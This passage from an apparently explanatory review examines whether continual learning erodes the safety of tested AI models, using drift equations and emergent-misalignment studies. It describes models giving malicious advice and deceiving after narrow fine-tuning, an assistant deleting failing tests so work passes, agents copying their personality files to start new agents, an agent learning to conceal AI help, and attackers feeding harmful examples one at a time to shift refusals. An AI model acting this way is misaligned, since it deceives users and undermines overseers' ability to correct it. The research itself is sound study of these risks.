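The restoring rate, k, is the share of existing drift that each update removes. The bias, m, pushes the system in the same direction every time. The last term is noise, where zₙ is a new random number for each update, with an average of 0 and a typical size of 1, and s sets the scale. If m = 0.001 and s = 0.01, the bias in each update moves the system a thousandth of the way to danger, and the noise adds a random step about ten times as large in either direction. At Composer's five-hour cycle, 1,000 such updates would take about seven months.

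| Restoring rate k | Bias m | Average drift after 1,000 updates | Typical distance from that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| −0.005 | 0.001 | 29 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

In the first row, the random steps partly cancel, so typical drift grows only with the square root of the number of updates. After 1,000 updates of size 0.01, it is 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32, and it would take 10,000 updates to reach 1.

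The bias moves the average by 0.001 at each update, and the average reaches 1 at the thousandth. The bias is only a tenth as large as the noise, but unlike the noise, it doesn't cancel out over many updates.

Drift compounds in the strict sense only when k is negative. In both of these cases, each update adds the same amount however far the system has already moved. At k = −0.005, existing drift grows by 0.5% with every update. The average after n updates is 0.2 × (1.005ⁿ − 1), which passes 1 after about 360 updates. The figure of 29 in the table means only that the system left the safe range long before that point. Noise without any bias would also take the system out of the safe range, with typical drift reaching 1 after about 460 updates.

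At k = 0.01, each update removes 1% of the existing drift. Average drift rises until the amount removed equals the 0.001 added, at 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1, and the system stays close to that level. A positive restoring rate doesn't by itself keep drift small, though. With a bias ten times as strong, the same system would settle at 1.

The dispute over whether drift compounds is therefore largely about the sign and size of k and m. Lessons from uncurated work act mainly as bias. If values spread through shared memory, k would be negative, because the more copies hold a value, the more notes they write about it. For the refusal rates discussed earlier, a negative k means that d, the most one update can change, keeps rising as the system changes. Researchers who expect alignment to carry over can point to forces that make k positive, such as users who correct mistakes, daily character training, or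 an owner who deletes bad notes. Reflection could push k in either direction. If Herd is right that an agent's values might settle into a stable set, the system would stop drifting, but perhaps a long way from the tested model.

Short tests would do little to show whether drift compounds. In the model, average drift after 100 updates is 0.13 if drift compounds (k = −0.005), 0.10 if it only adds up (k = 0) and 0.06 if it is partly corrected (k = 0.01), while noise typically shifts each system by between 0.07 and 0.13. Evaluators would need to test more than a hundred copies of each system to tell compounding drift from drift that only adds up.

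The model leaves out some of what worries Herd and Knoche. It represents drift as a single number, with constant k and m and noise that comes in small steps. It doesn't capture a sudden, very large change, such as a system concluding that a whole class of beings counts as people.

### Errors that grow with the square of the task

Machine learning has at least one proven case in which errors compound. In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert's choices. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the program's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

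Suppose a program has learned to steer a car in a racing game by copying an expert, and it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the expert met. If the car recovers from each mistake at once, the expected number of mistakes over T steps is Tε. But a wrong turn can take the car onto the grass, where the expert never drove and the program has no examples to copy, so it may go wrong at every step from then on. The expected number can then be as high as T²ε. If ε is 0.001 and the drive lasts 100 steps, the expected number is 0.1 for a car that recovers at once and up to 10 for one that doesn't. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure and quadruples the second.

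In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) note that this growth does occur in some tasks and propose a remedy. The program drives, the expert marks what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the program trains on everything collected so far. After enough rounds, the extra loss grows roughly as uTε, where T is the length of the drive and u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. When a mistake is hard to recover from, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than without this training.

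This is only an analogy for drift in a learning system. The program in the original result has fixed weights while it drives, and only its situation gets worse, whereas a learning system itself changes. The bound describes the worst case, not what usually happens. It also defines a mistake as a departure from an expert's choice, and there may be no such standard for a system's values. The growth rates differ too, since drift with a negative k grows exponentially.

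The closest match is probably text memory, where a fixed model keeps reading its own notes, and one bad note can lead it into situations that evaluators never tested. The remedy, expert correction, works well only if mistakes are recoverable, and k in the drift model represents a similar kind of recoverability.

### Attempts to find the sign of k

Several papers imply a value for k, though most rely on theory or simulation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports work by Lam and colleagues, who model drift as diffusion, the way a drop of ink spreads through water. In their model, an agent's behaviour moves away from its starting state at a rate proportional to how varied its experience is, unless some mechanism holds it in place. This resembles the case where k is 0. In their simulations, behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000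 interactions. The survey treats that figure as only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because real experience may be much more or less varied than simulated experience.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how text memory could produce a bias. Each time software summarises an agent's notes, some detail is lost, and a mild preference can come out a little stronger. A programmer who mentioned that she usually likes short comments might find, several summaries later, that her assistant has stopped writing comments. This is only an illustration, but anyone who can read the notes could check for such drift.

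Two other papers describe drift that keeps growing. According to *Agent Drift* (2026), changes in agents' behaviour feed back through shared memory and speed up further change, even though the weights stay the same. That would make k negative. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that safety inevitably decays in a closed society of agents that learn from one another. However, its theory concerns isolated systems, so it leaves out corrections from people, such as users who complain when an assistant goes wrong. Its evidence is a qualitative reading of logs from Moltbook, an online community of AI agents, which can illustrate decay but can't show that it is inevitable.

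Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, fitted almost the same equation to data and reached the opposite conclusion. In one of their tasks, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns, while the user pushed for a chattier style. At each turn, the researchers measured how far the model's predicted words diverged from those of GPT-4.1, their reference for staying on task. They estimated how the change from one turn to the next depended on the current divergence. The slope, −k in the notation above, was negative in all six of their fits, and they concluded that drift levels off.

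The slopes don't fully support that reading. Four of the six lie between about −0.96 and −1.25, and a slope of −1 means that the next turn's divergence doesn't depend on this turn's. Unrelated turns would give the same result, so these fits may show that there was little drift to carry forward, not that something pulled the model back. The most extreme slope is −2.4, and below −2 the equation predicts that each correction will overshoot by more than the previous error, so the divergence would swing more and more widely.

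Dongre and colleagues measured whether a model loses track of its instructions during a conversation, which is narrower than a change in values. The weights were fixed, and nothing carried over to the next conversation. To estimate k for a learning system, researchers would have to make the same kind of measurement over hundreds of updates on a system that keeps its changes.

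## The view that the design of the learning system decides

Developers who don't know whether drift compounds can still reduce its effects by limiting how far the system moves from the tested model, or by making it store its lessons where people can read and delete them. On this view, whether research on fixed models carries over has no general answer, because it depends on where a system stores its learning and how far that learning can go. The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* takes this position and argues that all the risks it describes are much more severe when learning is opaque and unbounded than when it is readable and bounded.

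### Readable or opaque, bounded or unbounded

Learning is readable if people can see what the system has learned, and opaque if they can't. It is bounded if there is a limit to how far the system can move from the tested model. In the drift model, this limit is a ceiling on Dₙ that holds whatever the sign of k. If the ceiling is below 1, even compounding drift does not reach a dangerous level.

A system's learning can be readable without being bounded, or the reverse. What a coding assistant learns through a one-page notes file is readable and fairly bounded. If the file grows for years, it stays readable but becomes less bounded. A small block of extra weights that nobody can interpret is opaque but may be bounded, while unrestricted updates to all the weights are opaque and unbounded. The post treats both properties as matters of degree, since some weight updates may be interpretable and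 some systems save a model's internal activity in a form that corresponds closely to a particular text.

If a system's learning is readable and bounded, a developer can check its notes for new values, notice when a value spreads between copies, and delete memories if the system strays too far. The post expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests before release would be enough for such a system, even if evaluators didn't simulate months of accumulated memory.

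A developer can limit the size of what a system learns more easily than its effect. The developer can cap the length of a notes file, but in Herd's example, an agent decides that some animals count as people, and that conclusion fits on one line. Evaluators would still have to check that a small memory produces only small changes in behaviour.

A company could also let a system learn without limits internally and release only tested snapshots, copies that no longer learn. The post suggests that companies might do this unless competitors or regulators push them towards another arrangement. They would give a few trusted partners access to the learning system for difficult research, and everyone else would get a new snapshot about as often as the company could test one thoroughly. The public would be using fixed models, and today's evaluations would work much as they do now. However, the company's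 own staff would use a system that had changed since its last test.

The arrangement might not last. The post predicts that open-source developers will release agents with unbounded learning once continual learning is widespread. If those agents were much more capable, companies would have a reason to release their own.

### What each design keeps and gives up

The starting-point argument favours systems that learn by writing notes, because their tested weights stay the same. But this kind of learning doesn't use gradient descent. The learning-rule argument therefore favours updating the weights, which follows that familiar rule but takes the system further from its starting point.

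Some designs fall in between. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four places where an agent can keep its experience: the current context, saved internal activity, external records, and weights that change in use. The table omits the current context, because it normally disappears when the session ends, and lists add-on weights separately from the model's own.

| Where the system keeps its learning | Does research on gradient descent apply? | What remains of the tested model? | Can people read and undo the learning? |
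|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and files | No | All its weights, with new text in the input | Yes, one entry at a time |
| Saved internal activity | No | All its weights, with a new internal state | Hard to read or to edit fact by fact |
| A separate module of extra weights | Yes, if gradient descent trains the module | All its original weights, plus the module | Hard to read, but the owner can remove the whole module |
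| The model's own weights | Yes | Less with each update | Hard to read, and the owner has to restore an earlier copy |

The separate module seems to offer the best of both. A common version is a low-rank adapter, which developers already use for fine-tuning. If W₀ is one of the model's original tables of weights, the adapted model uses

W = W₀ + BA

where B and A are much smaller tables that hold everything the system has learned. For a W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. If the owner removes BA, the tested model is back exactly as it was, including its safety training.

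But users interact with W, which includes the adapter. The rank limits the form of the change but not its size, since doubling every number in B doubles BA. The adapter can therefore override a refusal still present in W₀. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* adds that separate modules can drift over the long term, and that a system may use the wrong module for a task. Systems that combine several kinds of memory also need a rule for conflicts, such as when an adapter has learned to write decimals but a note specifies cents.

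A system can also get its extra weights without running gradient descent during use. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* described work by Sakana AI in which one network produces an adapter for another almost instantly. The first network has learned to predict roughly where thousands of steps of gradient descent would lead. Results from ordinary fine-tuning would apply to this system only to the extent that its predictions were accurate. Google's Titans, whose memory module changes while the model reads, is also a mixed design.

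### Whether notes will be enough

If developers can use notes to get most of the benefits of learning, they have less reason to let the weights change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field already treats continual learning largely as a problem of managing context.

The blogger HunterJay argues for continual learning through notes in *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026). After each task, the model would write a few short memories that stay in its context window, and longer documentation that it can look up when needed. He illustrates this with numbers that he says he made up. If the window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of it, 500,000 tokens are left for memories. A model that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each would fill that space in 50 days. By then the developer would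 have released a better model, which would inherit the memories, compress them and continue.

Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* shows how much this plan depends on choosing what to write down. A million tokens of screenshots cover at most about half an hour of an agent's work, and eight months would take 10 billion. Several months might fit into about 40 million tokens if recorded only as text and audio. HunterJay's model keeps 1,000 tokens from a 500,000-token task, so it discards 99.8% of what it saw, apart from anything it puts in the documentation.

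He thinks today's notes work poorly because writing them is hard. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and predict how that copy will react to the note. Developers could train this skill by having a model write notes after a task and rewarding it based on how well later copies do with them. Gradient descent would then shape the model's note-taking before release, when evaluators could still test it.

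Others made similar forecasts in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expected skills and context to solve continual learning well enough, and thought this would be clear within the year. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, described Claude Opus 4.6 recalling a data problem from an unrelated project two months earlier and planning around it. He saw this as on-the-job learning without any new architecture. That is one user's experience, though, and in a benchmark by Asawa and colleagues that June, the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

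Byrnes thinks notes have a more basic limit. He is concerned with open-ended learning by an AI without human input, comparable to humanity's invention of one new field after another since 30,000 BC. He doesn't believe language models can do this. If they can, he says, they will need to update their weights.

He supports this with a thought experiment in which developers train a language model on data that contains nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't solve tricky problems that go beyond the books. Ideas in the subject build on each other, so a reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication. To produce each token, the model passes its input once through a fixed sequence of layers, and it would have to work through the whole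 chain of ideas in that one pass. For the next token it would look at the books "with fresh eyes", because its weights hadn't changed. A student's brain would slowly change as she studied the same books, and after some weeks she would understand them.

A commenter, Alex, replied that a model doesn't have to do everything in one pass. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so it could write itself an explanation of matrices that its early layers could absorb quickly, and reinforcement learning could reward the explanations that worked. Byrnes answered that such notes would only add pages to the textbook, and that no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never encountered matrices. Alex agreed that current models would fail the test and became a little less confident that a near-future model could pass, but still found it plausible. According to Byrnes,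 nobody had run the experiment. He points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, which fits his view, but they might do the same if pretraining were merely the cheapest way to teach a model.

HunterJay and Byrnes could both be right, because they have different tasks in mind. HunterJay says that notes supply information, while real gains in intelligence come from the next model. Commenters under his post objected that notes can teach a model the rules of chess but not how to play like a champion. An assistant that answers a company's phones may never need such skill, but an AI that invents new fields of science would. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that unbounded weight updates may be necessary for the hardest work, such as mathematics or cancer research. If so, the starting-point argument would hold for most office work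 but could fail for some of the most capable systems.

The two designs also become more alike as releases speed up. HunterJay notes that if the 50 days between models shrank to a day or an hour, his scheme would be functionally the same as continual learning. For safety, the interval matters because a developer has time to test a new model thoroughly in 50 days, but not in an hour.

Even if notes are good enough, developers may still move to weight-based learning. HunterJay expects it to arrive eventually, and Knoche argued in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that it may be closer than people assume.

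### Whether readable memory is safe

People can read notes, but there may be too many of them. HunterJay's 10,000 tokens a day are roughly 6,000 words, which a person could read in about 25 minutes. If ten thousand firms each had one such assistant, reading everything except the documentation would take more than 500 people working full time. AI monitors could do much of this work, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* counts readable memory as an advantage for them, because they could see both what an agent knows and what it is doing.

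The notes may also become harder to read, because HunterJay's training method would penalise long notes to save space, which he acknowledges could push models towards dense text. Even a readable file doesn't show which notes affect behaviour. In a large store, an old entry can rank so low in searches that the agent never retrieves it, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls "functional forgetting". A warning could therefore stay in the file long after it stopped having any effect.

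Text is also easy to copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes values spreading through shared memory, and also a scenario in which an agent copies the files that define its personality and starts new agents from them. An agent that had learned through its weights would first have to get those weights out of the company. The post generally favours text memory and treats opaque shared memories as the greater concern, but it says that text may be more dangerous in this respect.

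The best measurements of harm from readable notes concern ordinary mistakes. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, tested four systems that turn an agent's experience into text. Mem0 mainly stores facts, ACE maintains a playbook, and Trace2Skill and SkillOpt distil experience into reusable skills. All four used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on three task sequences from the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues.

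Huang and Ma stopped each system partway through a sequence, froze its memory and split it into single claims. They then ran later tasks with the whole memory and again with one claim missing. The effect of a claim a is

Δ(a) = average score with the full memory − average score without a

They repeated each comparison five times and called a claim harmful only if the whole 95% confidence interval for Δ(a) was below zero. If a claim had no effect, this test would wrongly call it harmful about 2.5% of the time. The table gives the share of harmful claims, averaged over three frozen memories in each case. It includes RIKA, a system that Huang and Ma designed to filter out unreliable claims.

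| System | Database tasks | Cohort tasks | Codebase tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 11.7% | 13.4% | 12.5% |
| ACE | 20.2% | 18.9% | 23.1% |
| SkillOpt | 25.9% | 26.1% | 28.0% |
| Trace2Skill | 32.7% | 28.8% | 26.0% |
| RIKA | 3.7% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| RIKA, accepting every claim at once | 22.1% | 16.3% | 20.1% |
| RIKA, making every claim wait for more evidence | 5.9% | 5.3% | 6.9% |

The rates for the four existing systems are far above what chance would produce. They may be too low, because if two notes make the same mistake, removing one changes little. The systems that distil general skills had more harmful claims than Mem0. Some of these claims had gone out of date, some didn't fit the later tasks, and some relied on information the agent no longer had.

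The claims in the memory file were all in plain text, and some looked sensible. Huang and Ma identified the harmful ones by running tasks with and without them, which a reviewer can't do just by reading the file. But they could run this test only because the memory consisted of separate entries, unlike a model's weights.

RIKA immediately accepts a claim that task feedback directly establishes, such as the name of a database column. A broader claim, such as a rule about which orders count as revenue, has to wait until the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against it by three. RIKA deletes claims that stay below their threshold for three consecutive batches of tasks. Making every claim wait reduced harm about as much, but the agent scored lower on the tasks than with the full method.

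The study used one model for these measurements, and "harmful" meant only that later scores fell. It didn't test whether notes made the agent less safe, and RIKA's filter wouldn't necessarily catch such notes, because it checks only whether the evidence supports a claim. If a programmer accepted work after the assistant deleted a failing test, a note recording this would be true, so RIKA could accept it at once.

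## Does learning in deployment follow the same rules as training in the lab?

The learning-rule argument starts from the fact that most systems that learn through their weights use gradient descent, as their developers did before release. But the weights that gradient descent produces depend on the loss, the data and the order of the data. Developers control all three in the lab, and have much less control over them once customers are using the system.

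### The same rule with different inputs

The order of updates alone can change the result. Suppose one weight sets how readily the coding assistant writes amounts in cents, where 0 means always decimals and 1 means always cents, and it starts at 0.5. Each update from a firm that uses cents moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, and each update from a firm that uses decimals moves it a tenth of the remaining distance to 0. (This is gradient descent on the loss ½(w − target)² with a learning rate of 0.1.) Ten updates from the cents firm followed by ten from the decimals firm leave the weight at 0.29. Reversing the order leaves it at 0.71. If the two firms' updates alternate, it stays close to 0.5.

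With one update from each firm, the order would change the result by only 0.01. The gap comes from long runs of similar examples, which developers avoid by shuffling their training data. A system that learns in use gets its examples as the work arrives, perhaps a month of one project and then a month of another.

The source of the feedback changes too. Developers decide which answers earn a reward in the lab, but in deployment the reward may depend on customers' reactions, as it does for Cursor's Composer, or on another model's estimate of what those reactions mean.

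The system also influences what it learns from next. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that this can happen passively, when users react to its output, or actively, when it chooses its next input, for example by picking a tool. Suppose the coding assistant is slightly worse with one testing tool and starts to avoid it. It then gets less practice with it, and the gap in skill widens, even though each update is an ordinary step of gradient descent. A fine-tuning experiment on a dataset collected in advance can't reproduce this loop, because the model's answers don't change the dataset.

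In deployment, nobody checks the whole dataset in advance, either. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can filter everything a customer submits. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an attacker could instead show harmful examples to a learning agent one at a time, making them much harder to spot. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a long series of harmless-looking requests for chemistry tutoring that gradually shifts what a system refuses.

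A researcher with the same data in the same order could in principle reproduce the result, so these differences don't refute the learning-rule argument. But they do mean it matters how well researchers can predict the effect of data they haven't tried.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

The best-known test of that ability is a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues of emergent misalignment, the spread of narrow bad behaviour to unrelated situations. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw the request hadn't asked for. Afterwards the model also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and talked about taking over the world when asked about things other than programming.

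*Follow the Gradient* (2026), a later paper that tries to trace the effect back to the training data, describes the two controls. One copy of the model trained on secure code, and another on insecure code that the user requested for a harmless educational purpose. Neither became broadly misaligned. The insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and the apparent reason for writing it seems to matter. This is mildly encouraging for the assistant that writes attack programs at a security firm, as long as the firm's requests make the purpose clear.

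According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model. The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was about 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the results were interesting, but 6% on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

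Schreiber and Goldstein then ran a much larger test. They fine-tuned two copies each of GPT-4o and 12 open models, one on insecure code and the other on secure code. The open models trained on 5,400 examples in 43 steps. To look for misalignment, they asked each copy to finish 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code copy of one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote that it would end the friendship, while the insecure-code copy described hunting the person down with a gun.

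Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers measured emergent misalignment as the gap between the two copies, because even harmless fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's safety training. They trained every open model twice with different random seeds, which fix the random choices made during training.

| Model | Parameters | Gap in first run | Gap in second run |
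|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap, and a larger gap means the insecure-code copy was more misaligned. The other seven open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, didn't show the effect, but GPT-4o did. Its effect was strongest on a test of deception, where its misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points.

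The effect is real, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both runs. Three others showed it clearly in only one run, although the data and settings were the same. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. That threshold probably depends on the training data, because other researchers have produced strong emergent misalignment in a model with 14 billion parameters.

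The timing of misalignment may matter more for a system that learns in use. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model every few training steps and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the insecure-code task before misalignment appeared. In the first run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the task by step 8 of 40 and still behaved like the version trained on secure code. The researchers therefore recommend stopping early, which avoided misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill. They counted a copy as safe when its score didn't differ significantly from the secure-code version's, so they could have missed smaller changes.

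Continuing to learn from the same kind of work is the opposite of stopping early. A developer could halt the updates once the assistant stopped improving at a firm's tasks, but would need to test for misalignment along the way to know when to stop.

### What brings the effect on, and what removes it

Emergent misalignment isn't limited to models trained on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated bad advice in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the bad advice from any one area, but not after training on correct answers to the same questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than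 absurd advice, which matters in deployment because people are less likely to notice subtle errors.

They also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from a score. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. This is closer to learning in deployment than copying prepared answers is, because the model learns only from scores on its own attempts. Misalignment still grew as training went on. The researchers concluded that a general kind of misalignment must be easy for training to find.

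They think this happens because the model learned many characters from its pretraining text. Training on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, because that lowers the loss, and the character's other habits come with it. When they compared the model's internal activity before and after training, they found patterns that correspond to types of character, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made it misbehave, and suppressing it in the misaligned copies made them behave better. *Follow the Gradient* cites research from 2026 that also supports this explanation. Different fine-tuning runs converged on a shared internal direction for misalignment, and this broad solution was more stable and had a lower loss than one confined to the task.

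If this explanation is right, the danger of learning in deployment depends on what kind of character the assistant's behavior suggests, as well as on whether any single answer is harmful. For example, an assistant that deletes failing tests to please a programmer is arguably learning to act like someone who cheats.

Results on more realistic training data are milder. OpenAI's Wang and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on real coding problems didn't become broadly misaligned, though it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Training on ordinary human-written text made models mildly misaligned, mostly when it also made them slightly incoherent. One internal model without safety training already sometimes recommended suicide unprompted, and training it on harmless human-written data made this worse.

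The proportion of bad data mattered too. With insecure code, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the answers were bad, while with subtly wrong health advice 25% was enough. Most jobs probably supply a smaller share of bad lessons than 25%. But the researchers caution that they haven't found a lower limit, since other work has corrupted models with much less bad data.

The damage was also easy to repair. After 35 training steps with four examples of secure code in each, the misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, lowering the rate to 0.5%. A system that keeps learning from mostly honest work might therefore undo some of the harm without anyone intervening. However, the model trained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so its broader behaviour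 seems to have recovered more fully than its coding.

### Whether a surprise supports the argument

Emergent misalignment can be evidence for the learning-rule argument. Researchers found it by training ordinary models a little further, which is also what happens when a deployed system learns by updating its weights. The effect has appeared with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in models from several companies, so it would probably also occur after release. The remedy would probably carry over too, and a developer who noticed an assistant going wrong could try it.

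It is also evidence against the argument, because researchers already knew the full update rule and the effect still surprised them. Besides a shared rule, the argument requires that researchers can predict roughly what a given stream of data will do, and in this case they found out by running the experiment. They still can't reliably predict which models will be affected, as the three models with conflicting runs show.

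On balance, these experiments support a weaker version of the argument. They show that the kinds of failure found in the lab can happen in use, and they suggest remedies to try. But a developer can't use them to predict whether a particular firm's work will be safe for a particular model. That would require running Belrose's experiment, in which the system learns in realistic environments for a while before release.

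Such an experiment might have to be long. The misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein reported appeared late in runs of about 40 steps, and other effects take much longer to show. In 2024 Dohare and colleagues reported that ordinary networks trained by gradient descent on one task after another gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn something new. This is a different problem from catastrophic forgetting. On image recognition and reinforcement learning tasks, their networks eventually learned no better than a shallow network. Repeatedly resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random values kept the networks able to learn.

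Those networks were tiny compared with a language model, so the result doesn't show that a deployed assistant would slow down in the same way. But it clearly shows that gradient descent can have one effect early in a long sequence and a different one later, a change that a short experiment would have missed.

The learning-rule argument doesn't cover text memory, but text memory may still lead to this kind of generalisation. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Afonin and colleagues, who placed examples of bad behaviour in a model's context without changing its weights. With medical and security examples, 2% to 17% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, while insecure code had no effect. A notes file full of dubious shortcuts might have a similar effect.

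### A habit that spread outside its setting

Emergent misalignment comes from experiments that deliberately trained bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that arose by accident in the company's normal training. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming, and the habit grew.

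With GPT-5.4, the company found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to score an answer containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than an answer to the same problem without those words. OpenAI gave the reward only when the model had instructions to be Nerdy, but as mentions of the creatures became more common under those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion when the instructions were absent.

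OpenAI attributes the habit to a feedback loop. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which happened to mention goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Developers then used some of the model's answers as examples for further fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. When the company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

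OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex, to limit mentions of creatures.

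The evidence is limited because it comes from OpenAI's own account and rests on changes that happened together during training. OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. The account also describes new models that OpenAI trained one after another, not one that learned from users after release.

Even so, OpenAI took months to trace an obvious and harmless habit, although it had written the reward, chosen the data and could inspect both. A system that keeps learning would go through the same loop by design, because its own work becomes its training data. If it picked up a habit of hiding small mistakes, users would have no odd word like "goblin" to notice and report.

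The company measured behaviour across settings and found that a reward applied in one changed behaviour in the others. This spread is a particular problem for a system that many customers share, because a developer may want what the system learns at one firm to affect its behaviour only at that firm.

### Learning from a student with something to hide

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the OpenAI researchers, presents a system that trains an agent while people use it. The agent answers requests, another model judges the answers, and a trainer updates the weights, all at the same time. The group tested it on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, running on a small open model called Qwen3-4B. In the homework experiment mentioned earlier, a language model played a student who wanted help with school maths problems without anyone finding out that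 the work came from an AI.

The system learns from the message or result that follows each answer, and it does so in two ways. The judge reads the student's reply and gives the answer a score of +1, −1 or 0. If the reply also implies what the agent should have done, the judge writes a short hint, such as an instruction to sound more casual. The system then compares how likely the agent would have been to write each token with the hint and without it:

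A = log P(token | conversation and hint) − log P(token | conversation)

Training makes the token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. For a token with a probability of 2% without the hint and 20% with it, A is log 10, or about 2.3.

The language model that played the student then rated how well the agent's first attempt at each problem suited the student's wishes. The average rating over 36 problems rose from 0.17 to 0.76 after eight updates with both signals, and to 0.81 after 16. With the scores alone, it reached only 0.23. The agent switched from tidy, step-by-step solutions to explaining the arithmetic in loose, chatty sentences. In this setting, the researchers had also set to zero a loss term that normally discourages large changes to the model.

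An apparently ordinary user quickly taught the agent concealment. But the experiment doesn't show that the agent became deceptive in any wider sense, because Wang and colleagues measured only how well its answers matched the student's wishes. The simulated student also did the scoring, which may have inflated the results. Testing this model for emergent misalignment might not have found much anyway, since Schreiber and Goldstein saw no effect from insecure code in their smallest models. The experiment would be more informative on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

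In a later version of the paper, the researchers instruct the student to be confused, to want to understand the method, and not to ask the AI to hide that it helped. They could remove the bad incentive by rewriting a prompt, which a developer can't do with real students.

Such a system could learn bad habits that nobody intended, and those habits could be hard to trace. The later version tells the judge to score an action as good if the tool the agent used returned a normal result without an error. A coding assistant that deleted a failing test and then ran the remaining tests successfully would probably earn a reward. The system also logs every conversation and score, but it clears the logs at each update so that they always match the current version of the model. The records of the conversations that taught the agent a bad habit would then be gone unless someone had kept a copy.

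### When the update rule is itself learned

All these systems use a loss that people wrote and an update rule that stays fixed. Two designs from Google researchers change this. Samuel Knoche explains both in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*

Titans, which dates from the end of 2024, adds a small neural network that serves as a memory and changes its own weights while the model reads. For each piece of text, other parts of the model produce a key and a value, roughly a label and the content to file under it. The memory then tries to return the right value for the key. Its loss is the size of its error, and its update, leaving out a term that carries momentum over from earlier updates, is

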